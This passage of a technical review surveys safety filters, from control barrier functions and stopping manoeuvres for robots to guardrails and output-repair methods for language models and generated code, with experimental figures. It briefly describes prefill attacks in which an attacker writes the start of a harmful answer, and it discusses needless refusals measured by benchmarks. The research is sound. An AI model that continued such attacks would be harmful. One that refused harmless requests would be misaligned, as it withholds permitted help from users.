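- A method called gatekeeper simulates longer stretches of the original policy before the switch and keeps the longest one that passes.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper doesn't override the policy in any state where model predictive shielding leaves it in control, and sometimes leaves it in control in other states too. All such filters can be overcautious because they allow an action only if the backup could still keep the machine safe afterwards. For example, a robot may be about to turn safely past a pillar. If its only backup is to brake in a straight line, and it is moving too fast to stop in time, the filter will interrupt the turn.

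*BubbleCBF* (Amani, Alyaseen and colleagues, 2026) builds the recoverable set from sensor data as a robot moves through an unfamiliar place. The robot estimates the distance from various points to the nearest obstacle and draws a circle of free space, or bubble, around each point. The filter keeps the robot inside the chain of overlapping bubbles and limits its outward speed near their edges. Amani and colleagues prove that a suitable command always exists if neighbouring bubbles properly overlap and the motors are strong enough, and they give a formula for the strength required. An engineer can also use the formula to find a speed limit that suits the robot's existing motors. In trials on a real wheeled robot, BubbleCBF succeeded in every run, while a barrier filter based directly on the distance to obstacles succeeded in half.

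### How a stopping manoeuvre gives safety by induction

With people nearby, a backup also has to allow for movements the robot cannot predict. Römer and colleagues compute the whole region a person's body could reach in the next moments, given limits on human speed and acceleration, and allowing for sensor delay and measurement error. They do the same for the robot, allowing for errors in following its planned path. Contact is possible if the two regions overlap.

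What counts as safe depends on the robot's job. A robot that works beside people without touching them must have stopped completely by the time contact becomes possible. A robot that hands objects over or feeds someone may make contact if its kinetic energy is below the thresholds for pain and injury. Both rules follow ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots.

The robot always has a stopping manoeuvre that has already passed the check, and this can be proved to keep it safe by induction over the checks. The robot starts with a verified stop. If the next short piece of motion passes together with the stop at its end, the robot carries out that piece and keeps the new stop. If not, it follows the old one. In both cases it moves only along verified paths and has a verified stop at the next check, so the same is true at every later check. The proof does not depend on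 how good the policy is. A badly trained policy, or one that has met an unfamiliar scene, can make the robot stop constantly and greatly reduce its task success, but it cannot make the robot break the rule.

However, the guarantee covers only the rule as written. If a person walks into a robot that has already stopped, the collision counts as safe under the first rule. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken safety specifications in this way, so that collisions the machine could not have avoided do not count against it. This seems reasonable for a light arm at a workbench, but a car that has stopped in the fast lane is not safe.

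### When the obstacle lies straight ahead

Projection removes the unsafe part of a command and keeps the rest, but sometimes the whole command is unsafe and nothing is left. Suppose a robot is heading for a goal directly behind a round pillar, and its controller always proposes moving straight at the goal at 1 metre per second. As in the wall example, the speed towards the pillar may not exceed $2h$, where $h$ is the distance to the pillar's surface. The robot slows as it approaches. At the surface the limit is zero, and because the proposed command $(1,0)$ points straight into the pillar, the closest allowed command is $(0,0)$.

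The robot stops and stays there for good, which control engineers call a deadlock. The controller keeps issuing the same command, and the filter cancels it each time. The robot would have to move sideways to get round the pillar, but the command contains no sideways motion, and the smallest correction doesn't add any.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that a closest-point filter creates new resting points only on the edge of the safe set, at places where the uncorrected motion points straight out of the set. Which direction counts as straight out depends on how the filter measures distance. Choosing another barrier function for the same set, or a more cautious $\gamma$, does not remove these points. For a system that moves in a plane around one bounded obstacle, they show that the number of such points is odd under suitable conditions,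 so there is at least one.

The deadlock in front of the pillar hardly matters. It is a saddle point, so a robot reaches it only by arriving exactly on the centre line, and a slight sideways push frees it. Other deadlocks attract the robot from a distance. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) gives an example with a goal at the origin and a circular obstacle above it. The controller, a close relative of the projection filter, corrects sideways error six times as strongly as vertical error. When the robot comes down on top of the obstacle and begins to slide off, the strong sideways correction pulls it back to the top. Even a robot that started well to one side failed to reach the goal.

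Engineers can reduce the problem. Reis and colleagues rotate the function that guides the controller whenever its pull begins to line up with the obstacle, and prove that this leaves no resting points on the obstacle's edge. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* makes a more modest claim.

That 2026 paper says deadlocks are inevitable for a method that uses only local information, and it treats the filter as an addition to a route planner, not a replacement for one.

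### From robots to language-model agents

A robot that gets stuck behind a pillar fails at its task but harms nobody. Engineers who want to extend safety filters to language models start from cases where doing nothing causes harm.

*Human-AI Safety* illustrates the idea with a hypothetical conversation in which an assistant's advice could lead the user to put an unsuitable bowl in a microwave. The filter would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl, rather than block the reply or let the accident happen.

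Pandya and colleagues turn this into a working system, ReGuard, for agents that act through text. They first define failure by what happens in the world rather than by the agent's words. A margin function $\ell(s)$ measures how far the world state $s$ is from failure. For a car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total.

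The safety value of a situation is the best worst moment that the agent can still achieve:

$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

Here $z$ is the agent's internal summary of what it has read and done, and $\pi$ ranges over all the ways it could act from now on. If the safest steering would still come within 30 centimetres of an obstacle at its closest point, the value is 0.3. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. The cart's braking function works the same way, except that it assumes a fixed manoeuvre, while $V$ assumes the best one available.

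A single action $a$ has a score of its own,

$$Q(z,a)=\min\big\{\ell(s_+),\ \mathbb{E}[V(z_+)]\big\},$$

where the plus sign marks the situation one step later. This is the worst moment to expect if the agent takes action $a$ now and then acts as safely as it can. The same scores supply both halves of the filter. The monitor lets an action through if $Q$ is positive. Otherwise the recovery policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest $Q$. ReGuard thus makes no attempt to find the closest safe action, which would require a measure of distance between texts.

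Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for a language model, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate them by trial and error in a simulator. The finished guardrail needs no access to the weights of the agent it protects.

Their argument against refusal follows from the definition of failure. Most guardrails for language models only detect danger and block the output. But events continue after a refusal, so refusing is also an action with consequences and should be tested like any other. For example, if an agent's shopping cart is over budget and the agent does nothing before checkout, the user still overspends.

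The argument is sound, but refusal is still a good default in some settings. In control terms, it is a good backup policy whenever it leads to a state that stays safe. Refusing to give someone a poison recipe usually leads a chat model to such a state, but refusing to act when an agent is already steering does not.

#### The driving test

In the main experiment, a simulated car had to pass two round obstacles without leaving the road. The guardrail received a written description of the scene and chose at each step to turn left, turn right or go straight. The car moved at a constant speed, so it could not stop. This makes the experiment a fair test of recovery, but it also assumes the condition under which refusal fails.

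Driving by itself, ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A guardrail trained in a similar way, but with access to the car's true position and heading, reached it in 85.2 per cent and failed in 13.2 per cent. The gap roughly measures what ReGuard lost by working from text. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training on the task, succeeded in 39.5 per cent. ReGuard comes fairly close to the best filter in the comparison, but its failure rate is still far from the guarantees that robot filters offer.

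Pandya and colleagues then let three Llama models drive and used guardrails only to intervene. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three. They also trained a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. This version had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it raised an alarm. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected drivers.

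Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard barely helped. One of the policies tested succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs when it drove the whole way, so its skill was not the problem. LlamaGuard raised the alarm too late because it had learned to recognise an action that leads straight to a crash, but not one that makes a later crash unavoidable. The cart at 0.8 metres has the same problem, since a monitor that checks only its present position gives no warning while the brakes could still work.

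ReGuard's monitor overestimates the guardrail's ability to recover. It recognised 99 per cent of the actions from which the recovery policy would keep the car safe, but it flagged only 56 per cent of those from which the policy would fail and let the rest through as safe. As a result, it sometimes intervenes too late. This is a serious weakness in a safety filter, because letting an unsafe action through is more dangerous than blocking a safe one.

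#### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart's total under 50 dollars before checkout by removing at most five items. The test used only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded on seven (87.5 per cent), and the untrained version of the same small model succeeded on five (62.5 per cent). GPT-4o also succeeded on seven, without any special training. The experiment shows little more than that the method can run on a web page.

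Another test was closer to ordinary use of a language model because the guardrail could only give advice. A second language model played a human driver, and ReGuard sent it messages when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. Failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent of runs. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, they fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent, and ReGuard's messages became more emphatic, with the recommended action in capital letters. However, Pandya and colleagues put the correct steering action in the guardrail's prompt, so the test measures how well it persuades the driver, not whether it can identify the right action.

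### What the guarantees assume

Every proof in this field depends on a model of the machine and its surroundings. The model can be simpler than reality as long as it includes everything that affects safety. Krasowski and colleagues add that a hard guarantee is generally impossible if a disturbance has no upper limit. Even a correct model can be hard to use. One exact method for finding the largest recoverable set becomes impractical beyond about four state variables, and an arm with seven joints has fourteen, a position and a speed for each joint.

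A simulator can replace the equations, as it does in ReGuard, but the filter then loses its formal guarantee. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that reliable simulators do not yet exist for many of the things that agents do. A shopping cart is easy to simulate, but the response of a customer, a colleague or a market to an email is much harder.

The filter also has to know where things are. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, lists what it needs besides a correct calculation:

  
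fresh estimates of the state with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimization fails. The 2026 survey adds that the answer must arrive before the machine's next control deadline.

Sensing error forces the filter to slow the robot. Suppose the cart's sensor may be wrong by 5 centimetres and its reading is a tenth of a second old, in which time the cart may have travelled another 10 centimetres. A reading of 0.8 could then mean a true position of 0.95. The filter must use this worst case, so $h$ falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and the speed limit from 0.4 to 0.1. Larger errors slow the robot further, and the guarantee no longer holds if an error exceeds the assumed bounds. The guarantee for the filter of Römer and colleagues also fails if a person's hand moves faster than the limit they assumed.

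A safety filter needs someone to define the safe set explicitly. The distance to a hand and the money left in a budget are numbers, so a filter can calculate how an action will change them. Text has no such number for safety. Pandya and colleagues suggest that the definition could come from written principles or other AI models, but a learned judge makes mistakes, and the filter would enforce those too. Repairing text therefore has to start from something less precise than a formula, such as a critique or a failed test.

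## The case for rewriting: self-revision of text and repair of code

A critique or a failed test can identify what a model should change, even though it cannot define the safe set. Suppose a static analyzer finds the SQL injection flaw in the bank-balance function. A selection system rejects the draft, and the generator writes another without any information about the flaw, whereas a rewriting system gives the model the flawed draft, the line number and the name of the flaw.

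The warning conveys far more information than the rejection. A pass-or-fail result conveys at most one bit, while a report that names one of 50 lines and one of 225 rules can convey up to $\log_2(50\times 225)\approx 13.5$ bits.

Rewriting also keeps the good parts of a draft, which matters more as drafts get longer. If a document has 200 passages, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of being safe, then on average four passages are unsafe, and the whole document is safe with probability $0.98^{200}$, or 1.8 per cent. Selection would need about 57 complete documents, on average, to find a safe one. A reliable editor would change the four unsafe passages and keep the other 196. Real flaws tend to cluster, so these figures exaggerate rewriting's advantage, but it still has one.

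Rewriting also helps the person asking. If one paragraph of an answer about storing household cleaners explains how to make a poisonous gas, an editor can remove that paragraph and keep the storage advice, whereas a system that can only accept or refuse the whole answer has to withhold the advice too.

### No equivalent of projection for text

All of this assumes that the model doing the rewriting finds the flaw and fixes it without damaging the rest. Projection needs no such assumption, because any solution it finds meets the constraint. Rewriting just draws another sample,

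$$y'\sim\rho(\,\cdot\mid x,y,c),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the draft, $c$ the feedback and $\rho$ the refining model. Nothing in this formula makes $y'$ safe or keeps it close to $y$. No distance measure or guarantee comparable to projection exists for text.

The case for rewriting therefore depends on experiments, whose results depend on what judges the new version. If the same analyzer supplies the feedback and grades the new version, a change that merely stops the warning counts as a success.

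### A model that criticises its own draft

An influential early example comes from the AI company Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chat model to be harmless without using human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and had it revise its own answers:

1. Give the model a prompt designed to produce a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app for the purpose.
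2. Ask the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It replies that the advice invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. Ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the break-in and mentions the legal risk.
4. Repeat the critique and revision on the new answer.

The instructions in steps 2 and 3 came from a list of 16 principles, and the system picked one at random for each round. Bai and colleagues generated four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts and trained a model on the revisions. They aimed to repair the model, but they also measured the revisions themselves.

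The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Bai and colleagues found the improvement harder to see when they read later revisions, but harmlessness scores rose with every round, while helpfulness scores fell. The scores came from preference models trained only on human feedback, so the scoring was independent of the model that wrote the critiques. However, Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end, where the later revisions fall.

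Smaller models did worse when asked to revise without first writing a critique, but skipping the critique made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

This is a problem for the argument about information. If a wrong critique works about as well as none, the improvement must come mostly from showing the model its draft and asking it to remove the harm. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway, because critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect and help it find subtler harms.

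The experiment somewhat supports the claim that users get an answer instead of a refusal. The revised answers were rarely evasive, and the model usually engaged with sensitive subjects. But in the wifi example the model still refuses, though it gives reasons. When the whole request is harmful, the draft may have no good part to keep.

### Replacing only the harmful passage

Full revision has the model rewrite the entire answer, even if only one sentence is wrong. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to go back and replace only the harmful passage. They contrast this with an earlier method, resetting, in which the model discards everything it has written and starts again. Resetting suits an answer that should have been a refusal, but it is wasteful when pages of useful code contain one offensive comment.

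When a BSAFE model has written something harmful, it produces a special marker, copies the harmful passage exactly, produces a second marker and writes a replacement. The copy identifies which words to remove, and the model then continues from the corrected text.

Training has to overcome a habit, since language models learn to continue text in the manner in which it began. Let $h$ be the text so far, including a harmful passage $y^-$, and let $y^+$ be a safe replacement. The training maximises

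$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{marker}_1\oplus y^-\oplus\text{marker}_2\oplus y^+\mid x,h)\big],$$

where $\oplus$ joins pieces of text and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The model learns to produce the correction once harmful text is present, but it gets no training in producing that text in the first place. Sel and colleagues used another model, Gemma 2 27B, to write 128,000 examples in which an answer starts well and then turns harmful, along with safe replacements. They mixed in ordinary instructions and mathematics problems to preserve the model's other abilities.

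Each policy can have its own marker, such as one for racism and another for sexism. An operator can then make one kind of correction more or less likely, or switch it off. For example, a medical researcher may need answers that a rule against medical advice would remove.

Sel and colleagues tested four small models against attackers who write the opening of the model's answer, including the start of a harmful passage. On 300 harmful prompts from HEx-PHI, the attack succeeded 61 to 77 per cent of the time against the ordinary instruction-trained models and 5 to 6.3 per cent of the time with BSAFE. On 100 test cases of their own, BSAFE reduced the success rate from 52–69 per cent to 6–9 per cent.

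Gemini 2.0 judged the answers, so the correcting model did not grade itself. The judge was not fully independent, though, because Google developed both Gemini and the Gemma model that wrote the training examples. BSAFE's rates on HEx-PHI are far below Saffron-1's 40.9 per cent, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models and judges differed and BSAFE had trained on answers that turn harmful partway through.

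When a chat service displays text as the model writes it, the user may read a harmful passage before the model goes back to correct it. The operator has to either delay the text or accept that the correction may come too late.

### Correctors trained for the job

A separate component can also do the correcting. Aligner, a 2024 system by Ji and others, trains a second model only to correct the first model's answers, so an operator can change the corrector without retraining the generator. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, divide this work among six specialists, including one for violence, one for social bias and one for profanity. A router identifies the type of harm in the draft and calls the matching specialist. If it finds no harm, the system returns the draft unchanged.

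The router and the specialists are adapters, small sets of extra weights that the system switches on when needed. They reuse the calculations the generator has already made for the conversation, so a correction starts quickly even after many turns. However, the operator needs access to the generator's weights, which removes one advantage of correcting outputs from outside.

For training, Campbell and colleagues took pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt from three public datasets, using the unsafe answer as the draft and the safe one as the target. The router's F1 score for choosing the right category (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was above 80 per cent on all three datasets.

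The results for the specialists are less encouraging. Two language models from the Llama and Mixtral families, independent of the correctors, compared each correction with the original answer. The trained specialists did well, but the same base models did about as well without the special training when Campbell and colleagues prompted them to correct the answer. Bai and colleagues' result without critiques is consistent with this. Once a model has a harmful draft and an instruction to fix it, special training or critiques may add little.

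Even the favourable scores are weak evidence that the corrections were good answers. The judges considered one type of harm at a time, and Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that this could miss whether a correction still addressed the prompt. A harmless but irrelevant reply could therefore beat a harmful one. Each draft also goes to only one specialist, so an answer that is both violent and bigoted may have only one of those problems fixed.

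### Rewriting against control during generation

Rewriting starts from a finished draft, and a system that intervenes earlier may do better. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on questions whose safety depends on an accompanying image. For instance, asking how to swing a baseball bat with full force is harmless if the image shows a sports field, but not if it shows a crowded office.

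In the rewriting system, a model answered the question as usual. GPT-4o then received the image, question and answer, and was told to keep a safe answer and turn an unsafe one into a refusal or a safer alternative. Liu and colleagues' own method, SafeCoDe, acts while the model writes its first few tokens. It compares the model's predictions for the real image with those for a blurred, noisy version to find which words depend on the image's content. GPT-4o also judges in advance whether the scene and question are safe. SafeCoDe makes typical refusal words less likely if they are and more likely if they aren't.

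MSSBench measures whether a model answers in safe scenes and declines in dangerous ones. A model that never declines scores about 50 per cent. MOSSBench contains harmless questions that look alarming, so a lower refusal rate is better.

| Measure and generator | No correction | Rewriting by GPT-4o | SafeCoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench accuracy, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.76% | 66.10% | 74.08% |
| MSSBench accuracy, Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.39% | 60.75% | 64.96% |
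| MOSSBench refusals, LLaVA-1.6-7B | 7.33% | 7.10% | 6.00% |
| MOSSBench refusals, Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.67% | 18.40% | 6.33% |

Rewriting improved safety, but control during generation improved it more. The difference in needless refusals between the two methods is especially large for Qwen3-VL-32B, probably in part because the rewriter was told to keep safe answers, and a needless refusal is a safe answer.

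The scoring may also favour SafeCoDe, although it is independent of GPT-4o, which supplied the rewrites. Liu and colleagues detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and SafeCoDe raises the probability of the same phrases. A rewrite that offered a safer alternative without using them might not count as a refusal. Two human annotators later found that SafeCoDe made the right decision in 74 per cent of 200 sampled cases, against 57.5 per cent for the uncorrected model, but they did not assess the rewritten answers.

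Evidence for rewriting comes from MSSBench, where LLaVA's answers scored 66.10 per cent after GPT-4o corrected them, while GPT-4o's own answers scored only 53.27 per cent. The instruction to look for danger apparently led GPT-4o to detect risks that it missed when answering the questions directly. Rewriting also works with models that an operator can access only through a company's service, whereas SafeCoDe requires the generator's internal scores for each token.

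### Patching code from an analyzer's report

A reviser can get more precise feedback on code than on text. In the usual loop, a static analyzer checks the model's complete program, and the model patches it until the analyzer finds no problems or the loop reaches its round limit. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) tests several versions of this loop. In one, called FDSP, the model explains the analyzer's report in words, proposes several fixes and patches the program with each. Another, Self-Refine, uses the model's own critique instead of an analyzer.

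They compared these loops with a method of their own, Steering, which intervenes before the program is complete:

1. Run the analyzer Semgrep whenever the model finishes a line and the partial program is valid code.
2. If Semgrep raises an alert, delete the flagged line and everything after it.
3. Add the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, with an instruction to ignore the recommendation if it conflicts with the task.
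4. Let the model continue from the cut. If the same alert returns, go back to the beginning of the program, since an early choice such as importing a particular package may be the cause.

Steering allows at most five such rollbacks. On RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks, it worked well with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models tested:

| Method | Program works | Program is secure | Both | Tokens written, relative to one draft |
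|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1.0 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3 |

Steering came within two points of FDSP, the best loop, while generating less than a fifth as many tokens. But it took 9.6 times as long as a single draft, compared with 8 times for FDSP, because running Semgrep after each line and restarting the model took time. The experiment did not test using the same number of tokens on fresh drafts, so it does not show whether repair beats selection.

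Self-Refine, surprisingly, did almost as well with no analyzer, which suggests that much of the gain came from having the model reconsider its program. All three methods also broke some programs that had worked.

The judge, GPT-5.1, was independent of the analyzers and assessed whether each program had a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Lunghi and colleagues compared its judgments with those of two software engineers on 50 programs. It agreed with one engineer 74 per cent of the time and with the other 72 per cent. The engineers agreed with each other only 66 per cent of the time, so a difference of two or three percentage points between methods means little.

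The gains would have looked much larger with the analyzers as judges. Steering raised the share of working programs with no alerts by 47 points, but raised the share that GPT-5.1 rated both working and secure by only 12. Across three models and four analyzer-guided methods, all 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement with the analyzers as judges, but only two did with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

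### When the report is wrong or the fix is hard

The two other models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, did not benefit. With Steering, the share of the larger model's programs that were both working and secure fell from 34.7 to 30.6 per cent. The results also depended on the kind of fix. One common alert calls for replacing Python's standard parser for XML, a data format, with a hardened version. The change is small, and on two of the three models Steering solved this problem more often than it broke the program.

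Another alert concerns `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Removing it from a calculator means writing a new way to evaluate the user's formulas, and precise information about the flaw is of little use to a model that cannot do this. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash solved the problem in 21 of 33 cases and never broke the program. The larger Qwen model solved it in 2 of 63 cases and broke the program in 23.

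A false alert can harm a repair more than a missed flaw. BaxBench, a set of web applications, runs each application in an isolated container and requires it to accept connections from outside. Semgrep flags the setting that allows these connections as dangerous. In 79 of 83 cases the models removed the setting, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of working applications fell from 65.9 to 48 per cent. Successful attacks also fell, from 32.1 to 22.2 per cent, but partly because applications had become unreachable.

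Human programmers often ignore false alarms and leave their code intact, whereas a model tends to change its code in response. Selection would have the same problem, since a filter based on the same alert would reject every program that followed the instructions. With either method, the operator first has to remove alerts that contradict the task.

Analyzers also miss most flaws of some kinds. On SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with its own security tests, Semgrep and a second analyzer called Bandit flagged at most 5.6 per cent of the programs that worked but were insecure. For the remaining programs, the repair loop had no reported flaws to fix.

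### Feedback from a working attack

Attacking a program is a more reliable way to show that it is unsafe. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) built FALCON, a system that gives the coding model a record of a successful attack. For the bank-balance function, FALCON might write a short script that enters a piece of SQL instead of a customer's name. It runs the script in a sandbox, a closed environment where the script can do no damage, and records what the function does. If the function returns every customer's balance, FALCON gives the coding model the script, the record and an explanation of the violation.

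FALCON does not let the attacking model decide whether its own attack worked. It first rejects misleading scripts, such as one that performs the forbidden operation itself instead of making the function do it. It then looks for crashes and applies 21 fixed rules for recognising the effects of known weaknesses. A language model judges the record only if these checks are inconclusive.

Judging what a program did is easier than working out from its source code what it might do. In tests with known answers, GPT-5.2 was right 61 per cent of the time when it read the code and 88 per cent when it read a record of the program running. Given the fixed rules, FALCON's full procedure was right more than 98 per cent of the time.

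Le and colleagues then compared four kinds of feedback on CWEval, each with GPT-5.4-mini as the coding model and up to five rounds of repair. They scored the results with CWEval's own tests, which were independent because none of the feedback systems had access to them. The table gives each improvement in percentage points.

| Source of feedback | Improvement by its own verdict | Improvement on the hidden tests |
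|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL, a static analyzer | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| A language model reading the code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| A language model writing tests with expected results | 11.8 | −1.7 |

With FALCON, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 61.3 to 86.6 per cent. This is the best evidence that the content of feedback matters, because the coding model and the number of rounds were the same throughout. The language models that read the code or wrote tests also supplied plenty of information, but much of it was wrong, and revisions based on it either didn't help or made results slightly worse. Feedback from a working attack is less likely to be wrong, and it gives the coding model the exact input that its next version has to handle.

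CWEval may suit FALCON particularly well because Le and colleagues wrote FALCON's rules from MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, and CWEval takes its tasks from the same catalogue. However, they did not consult the benchmark's tests or adjust the rules to its results. Most CWEval tasks are also much smaller than a real software project.

SusVibes is closer to ordinary work, with 186 tasks in which an agent changes an existing Python project. Separate test suites, again independent of FALCON, check function and security. Averaged over three agent programs, FALCON raised the share of GPT-5.4's changes that passed the security criterion from 20.3 to 25.3 per cent. The share that passed the functional criterion also rose slightly, from 68.8 to 71 per cent. But FALCON can report only the attacks that it tries, and about three quarters of the changes still failed on security.

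## Whether a corrected output still works as a whole

FALCON's repairs made programs more secure and left slightly more of them working than before. Other repairs do more damage. Supporters of selection explain that a generator is competent in situations like those it learned from, but a correction can leave a robot or an unfinished text in a situation that no training example covers, and the generator has to continue from there. Supporters of repair reply that this depends on the correction, because slowing a robot arm on its planned path changes far less than pushing it off that path.

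Robots provide the most direct test because the policy keeps acting after each correction, so any loss of coherence affects how often it finishes the task.

### Slowing the arm or pushing it aside

Römer and colleagues designed their filter, PACS (path-consistent safety filtering), around this distinction. PACS joins the movements in an action chunk into one smooth path and changes only how fast the arm follows it. They compared it with a control barrier function, which may steer the arm off its path to avoid an approaching object.

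The simulated robot had to lift a block, move a can or fit a square nut onto a peg while a ball moved across the table in fixed patterns. The policy had learned each task from 200 human demonstrations. The table gives success rates over 100 runs.

| Set-up | Block | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, gripper controlled directly | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| No filter, PACS's joint controller | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
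| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, no contact allowed while moving | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Comparing 91 per cent with 4 would exaggerate the barrier function's effect, since only the set-up in the first row controls the gripper directly. The others convert gripper movements into joint movements, which alone lowers the average to 70 per cent. Most of that drop is on the nut, the hardest task, and Römer and colleagues attribute it to small inaccuracies in the conversion. Compared with the 70 per cent baseline, braking has practically no effect on success, while pushing the arm aside nearly eliminates it. The complete PACS system still fails with the nut about two times in three.

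Römer and colleagues attribute the barrier function's failures to the states it leads to. The demonstrations contain no evasive movements, so when the filter pushes the arm aside, it puts the arm in a state the policy has rarely or never encountered. The policy's next chunk is less reliable there and may take the arm further from the demonstrated states. Suppose the policy makes an unrecoverable mistake in 0.1 per cent of steps in familiar states and in 2 per cent of steps elsewhere. It then completes a 200-step task 82 per cent of the time if the arm stays in familiar states, but only 12 per cent if the arm spends half the steps outside them.

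Braking avoids this problem only if the policy's inputs still resemble its training data when the arm slows. Römer and colleagues therefore gave the real robot's policy camera images and joint angles but no speeds. The robot succeeded at sorting blocks beside a person in 80 per cent of 30 runs with PACS and 43 per cent with the barrier function. Without a filter it succeeded in 77 per cent, but it broke the safety rule in every run. Recorded gripper positions show that the barrier function often pushed the arm outside the region that the demonstrations covered.

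Römer and colleagues were testing their own method, and the baseline may have been poorly tuned, since it lifted a block in only 11 per cent of runs. The gap on the real robot is 37 percentage points, which is still large but little more than half the gap in simulation.

### When the obstacle stays in the way

Slowing down works when the hazard will move away, as a person's hand usually does. If a box is between the gripper and its target, an arm that can only brake will stop in front of the box and stay there. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), including Römer, raise this objection to PACS in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. They use a barrier function to push the arm aside and train the policy to continue from the arm's new position.

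They tested two vision-language-action models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.5, on a real robot arm, with an obstacle blocking the direct route in every run. They trained three versions of each model, each on 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more. The additional demonstrations were also ordinary for one version, followed curved or shifted paths without obstacles for another, and showed people steering around obstacles for the third. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the robot completed the task.

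| Extra demonstrations | Filter | Sponge into basket, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Closing drawer, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Sponge into basket, GR00T | Closing drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary | Barrier function | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths | Barrier function | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Barrier function | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

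All the unfiltered runs hit the obstacle, so none of their successes was safe. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so small differences could be due to chance, but the rise from 5 per cent to 65 or more is too large for that. The same filter badly degraded the performance of one version of $\pi_{0.5}$ but worked well with another, so the damage came from a mismatch between the corrections and the training.

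The variety of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With the number fixed, success rose as the demonstrations covered more ways around the obstacle. The skill also carried over to another task. After training on 100 obstacle-avoiding demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, $\pi_{0.5}$ closed the drawer safely in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 5 per cent after training on ordinary demonstrations alone.

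The filter was still needed after the new training. Without the filter, the $\pi_{0.5}$ version that had learned varied paths hit the obstacle in 20 per cent of runs with familiar obstacles and 50 per cent with unfamiliar ones. The remedy also requires the operator to retrain the generator, and avoiding that is one of the attractions of output repair.

But retraining isn't always necessary. Park and colleagues added a barrier function to an unchanged $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulated kitchens and living rooms, updating the positions of obstacles at every step. Across 12 combinations of task type and difficulty, the barrier function raised the success rate in seven and lowered it in five. The average rate rose from 61 to 69 per cent, and in one group of tasks the rate rose from 51 to 87 per cent. *VLSA* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, also reports that a barrier function increased task success,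 by nearly 10 per cent.

A likely reason is that collisions also make tasks fail. Without the filter, the robot hit something in 48.5 to 95 per cent of runs, depending on the setting, and knocking an object out of place can make the rest of the task impossible. Corrections therefore prevent some failures but cause others. On the longest tasks, however, success fell with the filter at all three levels of difficulty, in one case from 47 to 35 per cent. This is consistent with compounding errors, although the experiment did not test the cause.

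### Training with the filter switched on

If policies fail because corrections are unfamiliar, engineers could leave the filter on while the policy learns. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from rewards:

- Action replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. The substitute may be a random safe action or a prepared fallback, and need not resemble the proposal.
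- Action projection substitutes the closest safe action.
- Action masking restricts the policy's choice to safe actions before it picks one.

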